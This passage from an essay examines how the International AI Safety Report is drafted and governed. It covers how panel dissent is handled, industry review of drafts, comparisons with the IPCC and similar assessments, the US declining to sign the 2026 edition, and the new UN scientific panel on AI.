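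### From first draft to final wording

Bengio thanks the panel's members in the interim report for early comments that shaped its scope and for later feedback on the full draft. The rules provide for at least two panel meetings per report, which Bengio chairs. The secretariat collates the members' comments and coordinates the resulting edits. If members disagree about the content, Bengio and the secretariat look for a version that all members can accept. If they cannot find one, Bengio decides. The members then receive a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can ask to have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

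A panel member might think a draft's examples of cyberattacks by state-backed groups unfairly single out her country. She can ask for different examples, raise the matter at a meeting and finally have her disagreement printed, but she cannot stop the report from being published.

Many of the panel's members are not officials. In Bengio's 2025 list, the German and Indian nominees worked at research institutions, while the American, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce and the Kenyan at a ministry. The rules treat officials and researchers alike, but a ministry employee probably has to consider how the ministry will receive the text, while a professor may feel free to give a purely scientific opinion.

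On the CSIS podcast, Clare and Casper described how the 2026 edition was reviewed, though their account may not hold for the editions that Privitera led. Clare said that the writers had contracts with Mila, not the UK government, and that the secretariat was responsible only for delivering the report. Casper said the writers had to act on comments from some people with formal roles, such as advisers, but not on comments from industry or governments. He did not say which group included the panel members, who are formal advisers but are nominated by governments. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel "provided technical feedback only", which suggests that the writers could reject its advice.

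### What "full discretion" leaves open

Bengio states that the experts "collectively had full discretion" over the 2025 report. He also writes in his foreword that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". There is no public sign that a British official ever changed a finding.

But governments had decided a good deal before there was any content. The countries at Bletchley chose the subject, the UK chose the chair, and the rules did not allow policy recommendations. The UK also owns the copyright and published the report in a government research series, with a foreword by its technology secretary and a French minister. The experts had full discretion only within these limits.

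The influence of the secretariat, based mostly in the UK's AI institute, is harder to assess. Under the rules, it advised Bengio on which writers to recruit and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. This is ordinary support work, but it can affect the text. If 200 comments arrive in a week, whoever sorts them into urgent and minor influences which ones tired writers read carefully. By 2026, Mila's share of the secretariat had grown from two of ten members to five of 14.

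It is also unclear how much say other countries had in the rules themselves. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, and Oxford's AI governance researchers criticises the UK, saying it set the procedures unilaterally and gave the chair full editorial control (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*). The UK government says that the chair and the panel agreed the procedures. Both accounts may be true if the UK drafted the procedures and the panel accepted them.

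The word "collectively" also obscures how the rules divided power. When the 28 writers disagreed about a sentence, Privitera, as lead writer, could propose a compromise, but only Bengio had the authority to impose one.

### How dissent got into print

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member, who was then at Science Foundation Ireland. In the first, he objects that the general tone is "excessively negative". Bengio's text included the point that the future of AI was not predetermined, but Seoighe thought the language could leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He feared this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

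In the second, he asks for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and the regulation that could limit the harm. He also wants them to discuss human rights assessments done before AI systems are built and used, and he calls their absence from the report a significant omission.

Neither entry disputes a finding. Seoighe complained about balance and coverage, which are hard to settle by checking sources, because a report can be too gloomy even if every sentence is accurate.

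Seoighe sounded more satisfied when the first full report came out. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he explained that the report was meant to examine what could go wrong. He said Irish experts had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts, and "the team in the UK" had addressed this in later versions. The writers worked for Bengio, whose institute is in Montreal, so the team in the UK was presumably the secretariat. Seoighe may simply have meant the people he emailed with. Still, at least one panel member seems to have seen the British staff as the people who fixed the text.

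Seoighe said most of the disagreement was about how fast AI would develop and how soon the risks would become real. Some contributors thought people could lose control of AI fairly soon, while others thought this could be decades away. There were similar doubts about the size and timing of the risks from cyberattacks and misuse. His account fits the 2025 edition, which ties the near-term risk of losing control to the pace of progress. But Seoighe was not one of the writers. He described himself as a conduit between the report and Ireland's AI experts, and he got at least one detail wrong. He said one of those experts, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group, but Bengio lists her as a senior adviser.

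Neither full report lists a page of differing views in its table of contents. The panel members may have been content, or may have decided that a printed objection was not worth the trouble. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the rules do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies.

Ireland's success on human rights may also have been short-lived. When Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, they left broader concerns, including human rights, to other assessments. Bengio says this followed extensive consultation, but the chair decides the report's scope.

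### Keeping companies at a distance

For the interim report, Bengio took no input from company representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest. However, Japan's nominee to the panel, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony. After publication, Bengio invited companies to submit evidence for the full report. He explained that they had driven most of the recent advances in AI and had done some of the research on risk that the report cites.

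Companies have reviewed drafts since then. The list of industry reviewers had 14 entries in 2025 and 18 in 2026, when OpenAI first appeared on it and Zhipu no longer did. Casper told the CSIS podcast that "one very prominent AI organization" disliked a paragraph in the 2026 edition and failed to get it changed. This is reassuring, but it is only one case. Companies must sometimes have succeeded, since they know their own models best and a review that never changed anything would be pointless.

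As another safeguard, Bengio puts an asterisk in the 2025 edition's reference list beside any report published by a for-profit AI company, and beside any preprint (a paper posted without peer review) if at least half of its authors work for such companies. He relied on the affiliations listed in the papers and warns that the labels are for information only and may not be exhaustive.

The rule misses some company research. Of the two listed papers on training language models with human feedback, the preprint by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic has an asterisk, but the paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, has none, presumably because it appeared at a peer-reviewed conference. A preprint with five company authors out of twelve would also go unmarked, as would a university study that a company had paid for. The asterisks help readers see where a paragraph relies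 on company sources, but an unmarked source is not necessarily independent.

Companies also affect the report by keeping data private. Pouget and colleagues point out that much of the best data on advanced AI is proprietary, and that the interim report's writers had no mechanism for using it. Even an independent team that can reject a company's edits cannot summarise test results the company never publishes.

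### Speed and independence, or political ownership

The report was modelled on the IPCC, and Clare was still describing it as an IPCC-style evidence base in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). But the IPCC gives governments far more power over the text. Pouget and colleagues describe three older assessments that make useful comparisons:

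| Assessment | What governments do with the text | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | Representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line | The whole process typically takes five to seven years |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | Member states help set the scope and approve the summary, usually in less detail | More flexible, but less consistent and less relevant to policy |
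| UNSCEAR (radiation) | Governments supply data and review drafts, but do not approve them | Works partly because the science is fairly stable |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate panel members, who comment but do not approve | Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich |

In this respect the International AI Safety Report is closer to UNSCEAR than to the IPCC. Government approval is politically useful because a government that has argued over a sentence for hours and then accepted it will find it awkward to dismiss later. Pouget and colleagues think this is why IPCC findings pass so directly into national and international policy. They also see value in the negotiations themselves, since the officials involved meet again in other forums.

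But approval is slow. On the IPCC's usual timetable, a report that governments commissioned at Bletchley in November 2023 would appear between late 2028 and late 2030. Bengio's team published the interim report in about six months. Approval can also weaken the findings, because any delegation can hold out for softer language. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues think this danger is greatest where the science is most uncertain, for example in assigning likelihoods to future scenarios. Governments might have fought over the 2026 edition's forecasts and scenarios for 2030.

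Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single body can be fast, rigorous, independent, inclusive and politically accepted all at once. They propose two reports. UN member states would shape a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits over several years, while independent scientists would continue to publish a narrower one on advanced AI every year. Governments would have little say in the yearly report beyond, for instance, endorsing the questions it should address. That report would move from the UK to a permanent host, perhaps the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes.

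The analysis is not entirely an outsider's view. Kwan Yee Ng, one of its 24 authors, was in the report's writing group, and the Carnegie Endowment later reviewed the report's 2025 edition.

Its case for speed is stronger than its case for ownership. Pouget and colleagues admit that later imitations of the IPCC have gained less traction and that the IPCC itself has become more politicised. They also cite the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change that the UK government commissioned and the UN drew on, though the UN had no formal part in it. A good report can evidently influence governments that never voted on it, though they may find it easier to ignore.

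### The United States declines to sign

The United States had a nominee on the panel for both editions that Privitera led. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He did not think the report depended on American support, though he would have preferred a wider consensus. The Department of Commerce did not respond to questions about the decision.

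Bengio and colleagues do not mention the withdrawal in their list of panel members. They refer to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is still correct if countries and organisations are counted together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. Of the previous 30 countries, only the US is missing.

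Governments do not approve the text, so it is unclear what signing it would have involved. Presumably it meant staying on the list of countries that back the report. Why the US refused is also unknown. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been leaving international arrangements in general, as it had just left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

If the US objected to the content, the rules protected the text well. The US, where most of the leading AI developers are based, commented on the drafts, did not get everything it wanted, and could not delay publication. Under line-by-line approval, its delegates could have held up the summary until the other delegates gave way. If the US was simply withdrawing from international bodies, we can learn very little from the episode about the text's independence.

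Either way, the report lost some political backing in the United States, where that might matter most. American officials can now dismiss the 2026 edition as something their government never endorsed. But researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped write it, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts.

### A second panel at the UN

In the summer of 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report in Geneva. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

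Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different approach for the UN, with member states closely involved in the writing, because winning over governments was what the UN could do best. But governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help and left the content and working procedures to the experts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The world now has two expert-led reports on AI but still lacks one that governments approve line by line.

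The UN panel is more inclusive than the Bletchley process, whose advisory panel grew out of one summit's guest list. But the UN panel began with less clarity about who decides what. Within three months of the Bletchley summit, the UK had published rules for settling disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that the UN's member states could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel would define its working methods. This gave the experts more freedom but left them without an agreed procedure for handling objections like Seoighe's.

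Bengio leads both groups, which could help them share evidence, and Pouget and colleagues had suggested that the reports share some experts. They also warned that too close a connection could make the yearly report slower and less independent. Another risk is that readers who find the same argument in both reports will treat it as the conclusion of two unconnected groups. For example, the UN panel argues that by the time evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act, which is essentially the evidence dilemma from Bengio's other report.

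Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* disputes the UN panel's independence because of ties to governments and to a private fund with roots in technology wealth, and calls for each member's interests to be published item by item. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of such declarations, whereas the IPCC collects them confidentially for a standing committee to review. The 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report also call for transparency about contributors' interests. The contributor list in the 2025 edition gives each person's employer and notes that one senior adviser, Pascale Fung, contributed before taking a job at Meta, but it does not include shareholdings, consulting work or research funding.

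The UN panel has a more formal route to governments than the International AI Safety Report. The United Nations plans to use the panel's annual reports and shorter briefs in a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the panel, during the General Assembly session that begins in 2027. The International AI Safety Report has so far relied on the AI summits to reach ministers, and each host sets the agenda for its own summit.
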